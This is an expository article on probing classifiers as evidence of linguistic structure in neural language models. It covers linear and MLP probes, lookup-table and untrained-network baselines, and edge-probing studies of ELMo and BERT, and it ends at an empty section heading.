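# Probing classifier accuracy as evidence of linguistic structure in language models

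## What a probe is and what its accuracy was taken to show

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a neural network's internal vectors, while keeping the network's weights fixed. The property is usually something linguists have labelled by hand, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Researchers in natural language processing took up the method from about 2015, when neural networks were replacing systems built from grammatical features. John Hewitt, in the 2019 blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, points out that people who worked with the older systems at least understood the features they used, such as word classes and syntax trees. Neural networks instead turn text into long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret by eye, and a probe looked like a way to find out what the numbers represented.

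By 2019 probes had reached high accuracy on a wide range of grammatical tasks, and many researchers took this as evidence that networks trained on raw text had learned syntax and some semantics. The strength of this evidence depends on what the vectors contain and on how much of the task the probe itself learns.

### How a sentence becomes vectors

"Word" here can mean a word token, which is one occurrence of a word in a text, or a word type, which is the word as an entry in the vocabulary. Smith (2019), in *Contextual Word Representations*, counts both in the sentence "A word token is a word observed in a piece of text." The sentence has thirteen tokens, counting the full stop, and eleven types, because *word* and lowercase *a* each appear twice.

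For years, researchers usually gave each word type a single vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, and looked that vector up wherever the word occurred. Words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. The weakness is that a type with several uses still has only one vector, so *play* has the same vector whether it is a verb, a move in baseball or a show on Broadway.

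ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, are language models, which are networks trained to predict words from other words. Both compute a new vector for each token from the sentence around it. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) built ELMo from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, which processes a sentence one token at a time and updates a running summary. One half of ELMo runs from left to right and learns to predict the next token, while the other runs from right to left and learns to predict the previous one. ELMo's lowest layer computes a vector from a word's spelling alone, so every occurrence of a word has the same vector there. The two recurrent layers above it each join the outputs of the two directions into one vector per token. Using these context-dependent vectors, Peters and colleagues found that the nearest neighbour of *play* in a sentence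 about baseball was another sporting *play*, and that the nearest neighbour of *play* in a sentence about Broadway was a theatrical one.

BERT is a transformer, a design that does not process the input one word at a time. Each layer recomputes every token's vector as a mixture of the vectors of all the tokens in the input, on both sides, with weights that depend on the vectors. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a blank, and trained the network to recover the originals from the context. They also trained it to tell whether one passage really followed another. The smaller BERT has 12 layers with 768 numbers per vector, and the larger has 24 layers with 1,024. BERT splits rare words into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, so a single word may have several vectors, and anyone who probes it word by word has to decide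 how to combine them.

A word's representation at a given layer is the vector that the network computes for the word at that layer. For the six words of *Soon she was running the office*, ELMo produces eighteen representations, three per word. Neither network received part-of-speech tags or syntax trees during training, so finding any signs of grammar in the vectors was interesting.

### The procedure

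A typical probing experiment on part of speech runs like this:

1. Take a trained network and freeze it, so that nothing in the later steps changes its weights.
2. Run a set of sentences through it and save the vector of each token at one layer.
3. Pair each vector with the label that human annotators gave the token. For English, the labels usually come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text with 45 part-of-speech tags.
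4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the vector.
5. Score the classifier on sentences that it did not meet in training. Its accuracy is the share of tokens it labels correctly.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov writes the network as a function f, its representation of an input x at layer l as f_l(x), and the probe as a second function g that maps f_l(x) to the property. This notation shows that the final score depends on the probe, its labelled data, the network, and the text the network was trained on, although researchers usually wanted a conclusion about the network alone.

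The simplest probe is linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the vector of the token, A is a table of weights with one row per tag, and b holds one constant per tag. Multiplying h by a row of A and adding the constant gives a score for that tag. The softmax function then turns the 45 scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. Training adjusts A and b so that the correct tag gets a high probability. On an ELMo vector of 1,024 numbers, such a probe has 45 × 1,024 weights and 45 constants, or 46,125 adjustable numbers. Geometrically, it separates any two tags with a flat boundary and can do nothing more elaborate.

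The other common design is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which in its smallest form has one hidden layer:

softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

Here g is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, not Belinkov's g, and Hewitt and Liang omit the constants from the formula for brevity. The bend at zero lets the MLP probe form curved boundaries and respond to combinations of features, whereas a linear probe can only add up evidence from each feature separately. With 1,000 hidden units, a common size at the time, the MLP probe has more than a million adjustable numbers, about 23 times as many as the linear probe. Some researchers preferred linear probes because they wanted to find information that was easy to extract. Others preferred MLPs, arguing that a network might well store useful properties in a form that no flat boundary can separate.

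### What probes predict

Part of speech is the oldest of the linguistic tasks. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2019) trace the traditional list of eight parts of speech to a Greek grammar of about 100 BC. The other tasks concern relations between words. A dependency analysis links each word to its head, the word it depends on. A constituent is a group of words that forms a phrase. Semantic roles describe who did what to whom, and coreference links two expressions that refer to the same thing. In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) put versions of all five tasks into a common format, in which the probe predicts a label from the vectors of one or two stretches of text.

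The example sentence, which Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, use to illustrate tagging, will do for all five if another sentence comes before it: *Ana joined in March. Soon she was running the office.*

| Task | Question put to the probe | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Which tag does *running* have? | VBG, a verb form in *-ing* |
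| Dependency head | Which word does *she* depend on? | *running* |
| Constituents | What kind of phrase is *the office*? | noun phrase |
| Semantic roles | What is *she* to *running*? | agent, the one who runs it |
| Coreference | Do *Ana* and *she* refer to the same person? | yes |

Finding a word's head needs a slightly different probe, because the possible answers are positions in the sentence, and longer sentences have more of them. Hewitt and Liang's simplest version scores each candidate head by multiplying the candidate's vector, a learned weight matrix and the dependent word's vector, then applies softmax to the scores across the sentence.

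### From high accuracy to "encodes"

Hewitt's post gives the general argument that if a probe predicts a property with high accuracy, relative to some baseline, then the representation encoded the property and the probe found it. Peters and colleagues made an early version of this argument about ELMo. They trained a linear classifier on ELMo's vectors to predict Penn Treebank part-of-speech tags, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on the first recurrent layer and 96.8% on the second. Taggers built for the task scored between 97.3% and 97.8%. They reasoned that a linear classifier adds little capacity of its own, so the experiment was a "direct test" of the representations.

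The difficulty is the meaning of "encoded". Belinkov lists terms researchers have used to describe a probe's success, including the quality of a representation and the readability or extractability of the information in it, and notes that these terms often lack precise definitions. They cover at least three claims.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that someone with unlimited data and computing power could work out the property from the vector. This is true of almost any vector that preserves the sentence. If the words of *Soon she was running the office* can be recovered from the vector for *running*, so can the part of speech of *running*, because a good enough tagger could tag the recovered words. A proof published in 2020 showed that, under certain conditions, a sentence and its representation carry equal information about any linguistic property. Hewitt compares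 this to training a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, which nobody takes as evidence that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

A stronger claim is that the information is easy to extract, meaning that a simple probe can find it from a modest number of examples. Most authors seem to have meant something closer to this, and experiments can test it. In Hewitt's testable version, the representation has features that predict the property, and a particular family of probes can learn to use them when trained in a particular way on a particular dataset. The features must also generalize to new examples and predict the property better than a baseline representation does. The experimenter chooses each of these conditions. An MLP trained on 40,000 sentences may easily extract a property that a linear probe trained on 400 cannot, so ease of extraction is a matter of degree.

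The strongest claim is that the network uses the information. If ELMo uses the fact that *running* is a verb here, then changing the part of the vector that encodes this fact should change which words ELMo predicts next to *running*. An ordinary probing experiment cannot test this because it does not change the network or look at its predictions. Belinkov observes that early work largely assumed that the network used the information.

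Information must be present in a network for the network to use it or for a probe to extract it easily, but easy extraction does not imply use, or use easy extraction. A layer may hold easily extracted information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a network may rely on information stored in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A low score therefore does not show that a property is absent, because the probe may be too weak to detect it. In the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take high accuracy to mean only that a property is decodable from the network's activations. They count comparing layers and suggesting hypotheses for further experiments among the proper uses of probes, but they reject the inference that a model uses a property from the fact that a probe can predict it.

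### What a lookup table scores

Even the modest claim about ease of extraction needs something to compare the probe's score with. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. It would be poor for predicting part of speech, and a toy example shows why.

A part-of-speech tagger can ignore context and give each word the tag it had most often in the training text. In a hypothetical training text, *soon*, *she*, *was*, *the*, *a* and *office* each have only one tag, *running* is a verb 45 times and a noun 5 times, and *play* is a verb 30 times and a noun 20 times. The tagger then gets all six words right in *Soon she was running the office* and four out of five in *She was running a play*, where it calls *play* a verb. It scores ten out of eleven, or 91%, although the only grammatical information it uses is a list of each word's most common tag.

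Real text gives much the same figure. Charniak and colleagues showed in 1993 that a tagger of this kind is about 90% correct. Manning and Schütze call this surprisingly high in their textbook chapter *Part-of-Speech Tagging*. Many English words have only one possible tag, and most of the others usually take the same one. Using the Penn Treebank, Zhang and Bowman measured 89.9% for the lookup table and 97.0% for a probe on their best language model. The network therefore added about seven points, which removed about 70% of the table's errors. That is a real contribution, but a much smaller one than the 97% suggests on its own.

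The comparison matters because a probe can learn the table itself. If a vector identifies its word, the probe can memorise in training which tag goes with which word. Researchers therefore often report a lexical baseline, the score of the same probe on context-free word vectors. This probe must give every token of a type the same tag, so whatever a contextual representation scores above the baseline must come from context. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, the context-free layer of one of their best language models scored 90.6%, hardly better than the table. With only 1% of the labelled sentences, though, the table fell to 81.8% while the context-free layer still scored 89.7%. This is probably because words with similar uses have similar vectors, so the probe can predict tags reasonably well for words it never saw in training.

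How far a language model can beat the table depends on the task. Zhang and Bowman also tested supertags, a set of 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table scored 71.6% and the best language model 93.1%, a gap three times as wide as the one for part of speech. A high score on supertags is therefore better evidence that the vectors contain information about sentence structure.

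A probe that beats the lexical baseline may still rely partly on memorised words, combining them with other information in the vector. Hewitt illustrates this with an invented language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network whose representations separate Q from the other two but do not separate R from S. If the vectors also encode each word's identity, the probe can memorise which words are R and which are S, and so learn a three-way distinction that the network does not make. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure (2019) compares a probe's accuracy with its capacity for this kind of memorisation.

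## Early probing studies and the untrained networks that nearly matched trained ones, 2015 to early 2019

Researchers had seen probes memorise their training data before Hewitt and Liang found a way to measure the problem. The clearest sign was that a probe on an untrained network with random weights could tag words almost as well as a probe on a trained network, given enough labelled sentences to learn from.

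### From word vectors to hidden layers

The earliest probes worked on context-free word vectors. *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015) compared six methods of making such vectors in seven languages. A linear classifier predicted a property of a word from that word's vector alone, such as its part of speech, tense or case, or the part of speech of its head. It reached 94.4% accuracy on part of speech with skip-gram vectors, which come from a network trained to predict the words around a given word.

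A linear classifier of this kind divides the vector space into one convex region per class, so a high score means that most words of a class lie in the same convex region. Köhn drew on this geometry to conclude that word vectors capture a range of syntactic and morphological information. Always guessing the most common label gave the lowest reference score, and the lookup table gave the highest, which is roughly a ceiling for context-free vectors. When researchers later probed vectors computed from context, they used the table's score as the baseline to exceed.

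According to Belinkov, the first probing studies may have been two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and the other by Gupta and colleagues. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight probed the hidden layers of a translation network, and Ettinger and colleagues probed vectors that represent whole sentences.

The name "probe" comes from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of an image network to see how well it could predict the image's class. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% near the output. Alain and Bengio explained that the layers rearrange the information in the image into a form that a linear classifier can use. The layers cannot add information about the image, because each computes its output only from earlier ones.

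Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers, with the largest drop at the first step that replaces negative numbers with zero. They gave this result only a few lines because others had already studied random projections, but it meant that a probe could succeed even when the network had learned nothing.

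### Sentence vectors and translation networks

Early work on language mostly used controls other than untrained networks. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) probed vectors representing whole sentences. Its main network was an LSTM autoencoder, which compresses a sentence into one vector and tries to rebuild the sentence from it. In the word-order task, an MLP probe received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicted which word came first. The probe was right 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

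A plain average of the word vectors contains no record of their order, yet the word-order probe scored 70% on it. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two words, the score fell by only about three points. Most of the 70% therefore came from the tendency of some English words to precede others. When they shuffled the words of every sentence, the probe's accuracy dropped to chance on the averaged vectors but stayed about the same on the LSTM autoencoder's vectors. This is good support for their conclusion that the autoencoder's vectors encode word order. They also found that a probe for which words a sentence contains tended to memorise which words usually had the answer "yes", and they redesigned the dataset to prevent this.

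Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, probed LSTM translation networks trained on TED talks. On the German-to-English network, an MLP probe predicted part of speech with 91.1% accuracy from the context-free word vectors, 93.6% from the first recurrent layer and 93.5% from the second. For French the scores were 92.1%, 95.1% and 94.6%. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that lower layers capture word structure better, and suggested that higher layers focus more on meaning.

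The word vectors gave them a lexical baseline, but they reported no untrained network, so their scores cannot separate the effect of learning to translate from the effect of passing words through an LSTM. Another of their comparisons avoids this weakness because its encoders all had the same design. On German part of speech, an encoder trained to translate German into English scored 93.5%, one trained to translate it into Arabic scored 92.7%, and one trained to reproduce the German sentence scored 89.3%. These differences very probably come from training.

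*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences, and used them to probe sentence vectors from three kinds of encoder, both trained and untrained. The untrained encoders took trained word vectors as input, and only the layers above had random weights. The LSTM in the table below builds its sentence vector by max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value across the sentence.

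| Task (accuracy, %) | Averaged word vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained on English–German translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Number of the subject | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| Sequence of top constituents | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 |
| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 |
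| Whether a noun or verb is replaced | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 |

Training made almost no difference on tense, and averaged word vectors did just as well. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to redundancy, since in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. Training on translation helped most with the top constituents, adding ten points, but made individual words much harder to recover.

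Conneau and colleagues concluded that this LSTM architecture "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations", meaning biases built into the network's design before any learning. They could not say what these biases were. The score on replaced words puzzled them most, because the replaced word could be anywhere in the sentence, so information about position should not help to find it.

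### One architecture with four kinds of training, and with none

Zhang and Bowman tested which training task teaches a network the most about syntax. They trained LSTMs of the same size on news text, each on one of four tasks: language modelling, translation from English to German, autoencoding, or skip-thought (predicting a neighbouring sentence). They left another LSTM untrained, with all its weights, including its word vectors, set to random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. The probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, predicted either the part of speech or the supertag of each token.

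Networks trained on language modelling did best. With all the labelled sentences, the top part-of-speech scores were 97.0% for language modelling, 96.0% for translation, 95.6% for skip-thought and 93.1% for autoencoding. The untrained network scored higher than the best autoencoder on both part-of-speech tags (93.8%) and supertags (85.4%, compared with 84.5%).

Zhang and Bowman then repeated the experiment with smaller samples of the labelled sentences. The scores below are for the best layer of each network.

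| Share of labelled sentences | Lookup table | Untrained LSTM | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

When the probe had all its training data, the untrained network was about 3 points behind the best language model on part of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. It beat the lookup table by 3.9 points on part of speech and 13.8 on supertags, more than half of the language model's gains of 7.1 and 21.5. With 1% of the data, a few hundred sentences, it fell below the table on both tasks. Its part-of-speech score of 79.5% came from the random word vectors at the bottom, and its recurrent layers reached 74.5% at best. The best autoencoder,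 which had scored lower than the untrained network when the probe had all the data, now scored 84.2%.

Zhang and Bowman explained this by memorisation. In *Soon she was running the office*, the untrained network's vector for *running* contains some information about the words around it. Given tens of thousands of labelled sentences, a probe can learn that *running* after *was* has the tag VBG, along with thousands of other such combinations. A few hundred sentences contain too few of the combinations in the test data, and the untrained network's vectors give the probe little other information.

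### How random weights preserve words

It may seem strange that a random network preserves its input at all. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, draw the explanation from older work on echo state networks. These are recurrent networks whose internal weights stay random while only a classifier on top learns. In a simple version, the network updates its state after each word by the rule

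h_t = f(Ue_t + Wh_{t−1})

where e_t is the vector of the current word, h_{t−1} is the state after the previous word, and U and W are fixed random matrices. The function f may replace negative numbers with zero, or it may do nothing, and Wieting and Kiela tried both. If f does nothing and the state starts at zero, the state after *she was running* is

h₃ = U·running + WU·was + W²U·she

with each word standing for its vector. After *was she running* it is

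h₃ = U·running + WU·she + W²U·was

These two sums differ, whereas an average of the three word vectors is the same for both orders. Each word's vector is multiplied by W once for each word after it, so the number of multiplications marks the word's position. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, random matrices tend to send the terms of the sum in nearly unrelated directions, so the terms interfere only a little with each other and a classifier can learn to pick one out.

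Earlier words have less influence if W shrinks the vectors it multiplies. How much less depends on W's spectral radius, which is roughly the factor by which each repeated multiplication by W stretches or shrinks a vector. Wieting and Kiela tried values from 0.4 to 1. At 0.8, a word five places back contributes about a third as much as the current word (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This suits tagging, where most of the useful context is close by.

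A nonlinear function f can also help. Cover showed in 1965 that mapping data nonlinearly into a space with more dimensions makes its classes more likely to be separable by a flat boundary. Wieting and Kiela used this by expanding word vectors of 300 numbers into sentence vectors of 4,096. An LSTM's update rule is more complicated because gates control how much of the old state is kept. Wieting and Kiela left open whether a random LSTM also forgets older words in this orderly way.

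A probe can memorise each word's part of speech as long as the word vectors differ from one another. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained network, the vector for *running* is no closer to *jogging* than to *office*, but it still identifies the word. When trained on all the labelled sentences, a probe on these random word vectors scored 90.2% on part of speech, almost as high as a probe on trained ones.

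### A test with neighbouring words

To test their explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict a nearby word from the vector of a single token. In the example sentence, a probe for the word two places to the left should predict *running* from the vector for *office*. The possible answers were about 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the treebank text. The untrained networks outperformed every trained network on this task.

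The result fits the memorisation account, since the untrained vectors contain information about the neighbouring words that a probe would need. It is also evidence against the view that probes on trained networks succeed merely by recovering those words. The trained vectors hold less information about them than the untrained vectors do, yet probes on the trained vectors tag better. Zhang and Bowman concluded that the trained networks capture substantial syntactic features beyond word identity.

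This argument is good but indirect. The test leaves out the most common words, such as *the* and *was*, which are among the best clues to a neighbouring word's tag. It also does not show how a probe on a language model reaches 97% accuracy. Such a probe may memorise some combinations and also use whatever the model learned in training.

### How much of a score comes from training

When two networks have the same architecture and are tested with the same probe and labelled data, any difference between their scores comes from training or chance. Chance was a small factor here, because Zhang and Bowman's two random initialisations differed by only 0.1 points on the best layer when the probe was trained on all the data. Language modelling therefore cannot account for all of a trained network's 97% score, since an untrained network scored 93.8%.

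The remaining 3.2 points are not a reliable measure of how much syntax the language model learned. Suppose that training produces a vector for *running* in which the tag VBG is easy to read, while the untrained vector contains only traces of *she*, *was* and *the*. With enough labelled sentences, both probes will predict the tag correctly, the first by reading it from the vector and the second by memorising the words. The gap will then be close to zero, even though training has changed the vectors a great deal. The results with less data suggest that something like this happened. When the data was cut to 1%, the gap grew from 3.2 points to 15.3 on part of speech and from 7.7 to 21.9 on supertags. Researchers later built this dependence on data into a measure called description length, which they also applied to random networks.

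Part of the gap between trained and untrained networks comes from better word vectors, not from knowledge of how words combine. Better vectors help most when labels are scarce. With 1% of the labels, a probe on the best language model's context-free word vectors scored 10.2 points above the untrained network on part of speech, about two-thirds of the full 15.3-point gap. On supertags, the context-free vectors accounted for only 5.5 of the 21.9 points, and the rest appeared in the recurrent layers. This is a second reason to prefer supertags as evidence about sentence structure.

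Results from untrained networks also affect how to interpret differences between layers. Belinkov and colleagues had found that probes predicted part of speech more accurately from the first recurrent layer of a translation network than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in their untrained LSTMs, where the first layer scored 93.8% and the second 90.3%. They suggested that it comes from the design of deep LSTMs and not necessarily from the training task. Belinkov and colleagues' measurements are still valid, but the pattern is weaker evidence that translation training leads lower layers to encode word structure and higher layers to encode meaning. The pattern did not appear in Zhang and Bowman's bidirectional language models, whose two layers scored about the same.

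Training can lower a probe's score. A part-of-speech probe scored 44.3% on the top layer of one skip-thought network trained on a million sentences, compared with 90.5% on the top layer of the untrained network. A property available in the input may become harder to extract when the training task does not require it.

### Random encoders for whole sentences

Wieting and Kiela measured how much two well-known sentence encoders improve on random ones. InferSent had learned from sentence pairs that people had labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. SkipThought had learned to predict neighbouring sentences, which took about a month of training. They compared these with three random encoders: an LSTM, an echo state network, and a single random matrix that multiplies each word vector before pooling. All three took pretrained word vectors as input, and training changed only a simple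 classifier on top.

Over ten practical tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence or the type of a question, the best random encoder scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought. The comparison somewhat favors the random encoders, because Wieting and Kiela picked the best of the three random encoders for each task and because SkipThought used older word vectors, which probably lowered its scores.

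Accuracy also depended on the number of dimensions. On question types, pooled word vectors of 300 numbers scored 81.5%, and expanding them to 4,096 numbers with the random matrix raised this to 88.8%. A classifier on a longer vector has more weights to adjust, so Wieting and Kiela recommended that a baseline have as many dimensions as the encoder under test.

On the probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues, the trained encoders, InferSent and SkipThought, had their clearest advantage over the untrained echo state network where word order matters, though not consistently. In detecting swapped clauses, the echo state network scored 60.3%, InferSent 65.8% and SkipThought 68.9%. In detecting swapped adjacent words, SkipThought scored 69.4%, the echo state network 62.9% and InferSent 57.3%. On the tense of the main verb, the echo state network and InferSent were almost level, at 86.6% and 86.8%.

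On the replaced-word task, Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, whereas the untrained LSTM of Conneau and colleagues had scored 73.3%. Wieting and Kiela's two trained encoders scored only 53.0% and 54.5%. The discrepancy may come from padding, the zeros that programs add to sentences in a batch to make them the same length. If max-pooling includes the padding, any feature that is negative throughout a padded sentence becomes zero. In one sentiment dataset, Wieting and Kiela found that this had altered 23% of the sentence vectors, and that 91% of the altered vectors belonged to the positive class. A classifier can use this difference without any information about language. Wieting and Kiela did not connect the problem with the replaced-word task. But when Conneau and colleagues used the LSTM's last state instead of max-pooling, no version of it, trained or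 untrained, scored above 56% on that task. Some of what looked like a useful prior in the architecture may therefore have been an artefact of padding.

Much of the strength of these random encoders came from their trained word vectors. When Wieting and Kiela made the word vectors random too, the best scores fell by an average of 5.4 points. Random layers on trained word vectors are therefore a stricter baseline than a wholly random network for testing what a network has learned about combining words. Tenney and colleagues used such a baseline for ELMo in 2019.

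## Probing ELMo and BERT for syntax and semantics, 2018 to mid-2019

Between late 2018 and mid-2019, researchers began probing ELMo and BERT. Four of their papers became standard references for the view that language models learn linguistic structure from raw text. All four compared the probes' scores with a baseline, and three included a network with random weights in the comparison. Later authors often repeated the findings without mentioning these comparisons or the limits the papers had stated, although several did mention the limits or tested the findings again.

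### Edge probing

Tenney and colleagues devised edge probing as a shared format for linguistic tasks. The probe labels one or two spans (stretches of consecutive words). For semantic roles in *Soon she was running the office*, the spans are *running* and *she*. Constituent labeling uses only one span, such as *the office*.

The probe works in four steps:

1. It shortens the vector of each word in a span to 256 numbers by multiplying it by a learned matrix and adding constants. Each of the two spans has its own matrix.
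2. It computes a score for each word in the span, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the weighted vectors. This step, called pooling, gives one vector per span, however long the span is.
3. It joins the two span vectors and passes them through an MLP with two layers.
4. It computes a separate probability for every possible label.

Pooling includes only the vectors inside each span, so the probe for *running* and *she* never receives the vectors for *was* or *office*. Any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in the vectors for *running* and *she*. The tasks are still easier than full parsing because human annotators have already marked the spans, and Tenney and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with those of systems that must also find the spans.

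They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the probe finds). The probe received each network's own context-free vectors for the lexical baseline and a weighted mixture of all the layers for the full networks.

| Task (F1) | ELMo, lexical | ELMo, full | BERT-large, lexical | BERT-large, full |
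|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations between entities | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |
| Average over all tasks | 75.4 | 84.4 | 75.2 | 87.3 |

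Part of speech has the highest scores and one of the smaller gains, because the word alone usually determines its part of speech. Even so, ELMo removed about two-thirds of the baseline's errors. Context helped little with proto-roles, which are finer properties of the participants in an event, such as whether the person doing something is aware of it.

Tenney and colleagues concluded that the vectors encode syntax more than "higher-level semantics". Their breakdown of semantic roles supports this for ELMo. Context added 19.0 points on core roles, such as who did something and to whom, which are closely tied to syntax, but only 8.8 on roles such as purpose and cause. The lexical baseline was about equally good at both.

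The large gain on relations does not necessarily contradict the conclusion. Although the task is supposed to require an understanding of meaning, many of its answers follow from single words, such as *caused* for a relation of cause and effect. When Tenney and colleagues gave the lexical probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it closed more than 70% of the gap with ELMo.

The conclusion fits BERT less well. BERT-large gained 15.7 points on coreference, slightly more than the 15.2 it gained on dependencies. Tenney and colleagues added the BERT results after first submitting the paper but still gave coreference as their example of a semantic task with a small improvement.

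### How much came from training, and how much from nearby words

To separate the effect of ELMo's training from that of its architecture, Tenney and colleagues kept its trained context-free layer and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices. The random version clearly beat the lexical baseline, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's average gain of 9.1 points over that baseline. This is good evidence that most of what ELMo added to its word vectors came from training.

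They also gave the lexical probe a small convolution, a layer that combines each word's vector with its neighbours' vectors using learned weights. This closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo with one neighbour on each side, and 79% with two. With two, it also matched ELMo on constituents.

The result implies that nearby words are enough to decide most cases in these datasets, so a high average score is weak evidence that a vector encodes the structure of a whole sentence. It does not show that ELMo had learned only the remaining 21%, because the convolution is part of the probe and learned from the labels how to use neighbouring words, whereas ELMo was trained without labels.

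Distant pairs of words give a better test. When labelling the dependency between a word and its head, the probe on full ELMo lost only 7 points as the distance between the two words grew from adjacent to eight words apart. Its scores fell much faster when it used the random version or the convolutions. Training had therefore given ELMo's vectors some information about distant words that neither the architecture nor local context could supply.

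### The pipeline in BERT's layers

For BERT, mixing all the layers worked better than using only the top layer with the word vectors, which suggested that the most useful information was in the layers between them. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) examined where in those layers it was. The classical pipeline was an older design for language software in which one program tagged the words, another parsed the tagged sentence, and later ones found names, semantic roles and coreference, often using the earlier programs' output.

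They trained edge probes for eight tasks on BERT-large and measured the layers in two ways. One measure used the mixing weights. The input to the probe for word i is

h_i = γ Σ s_ℓ h_i^(ℓ)

where h_i^(ℓ) is the word's vector at layer ℓ, the sum runs from layer 0 to layer 24, and γ sets the overall scale. The weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to one, and each task's probe learns its own. The centre of gravity, Σ ℓs_ℓ, is the average layer under these weights. Equal weights would put it at layer 12.

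The other measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. One sees only layer 0, the next sees a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1

and the expected layer is

Σ ℓΔ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

with both sums starting at layer 1. Suppose a network has three layers above its word vectors. If the cumulative scores for tagging are 90, 95, 96 and 97, the gains are 5, 1 and 1, and the expected layer is (5 + 2 + 3)/7, or about 1.4. If the scores for coreference are 75, 77, 81 and 89, the gains are 2, 4 and 8, and the expected layer is (2 + 8 + 24)/14, or about 2.4. The formula ignores cases that the word vectors already settle and cases that the probe never gets right.

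On both measures, part of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The smaller BERT showed the same general order. Named entities were harder to place in this order, because the probe labelled many of them correctly from layer 1 and the rest only gradually over later layers. For proto-roles and relations, the mixing weights were close to equal, so no group of layers stood out.

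The measures matched much less closely on location. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the largest mixing weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attributed the early gains to "heuristic shortcuts", meaning that shallow statistics are enough to guess many answers, while harder cases need later layers. If so, the expected layer depends on how many easy cases a dataset contains as well as on BERT. Later researchers also challenged the reported order of the tasks.

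Tenney, Das and Pavlick also tracked how the probes' labels for individual sentences changed across BERT's layers. In *he smoked toronto in the playoffs*, the probes on lower layers labelled *toronto* as a place. In higher layers, after the semantic-role probe had labelled it as the thing smoked, the entity label changed to organisation, which is correct because *toronto* is a team here. They describe this as BERT revising an early decision based on later ones. But the labels come from separate probes, each trained on annotated text, and the experiment did not test whether BERT used the semantic role to determine the entity type.

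They acknowledged this kind of limit in general terms, calling the work exploratory, recommending that it be combined with studies of behaviour, and writing that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". They left these caveats out of the abstract, where they state that BERT "represents the steps of the traditional NLP pipeline". They also compared BERT only with its own context-free vectors, not with an untrained BERT, so the results cannot show how much of the order of these steps is due to training and how much to the architecture.

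### A different account of the layers

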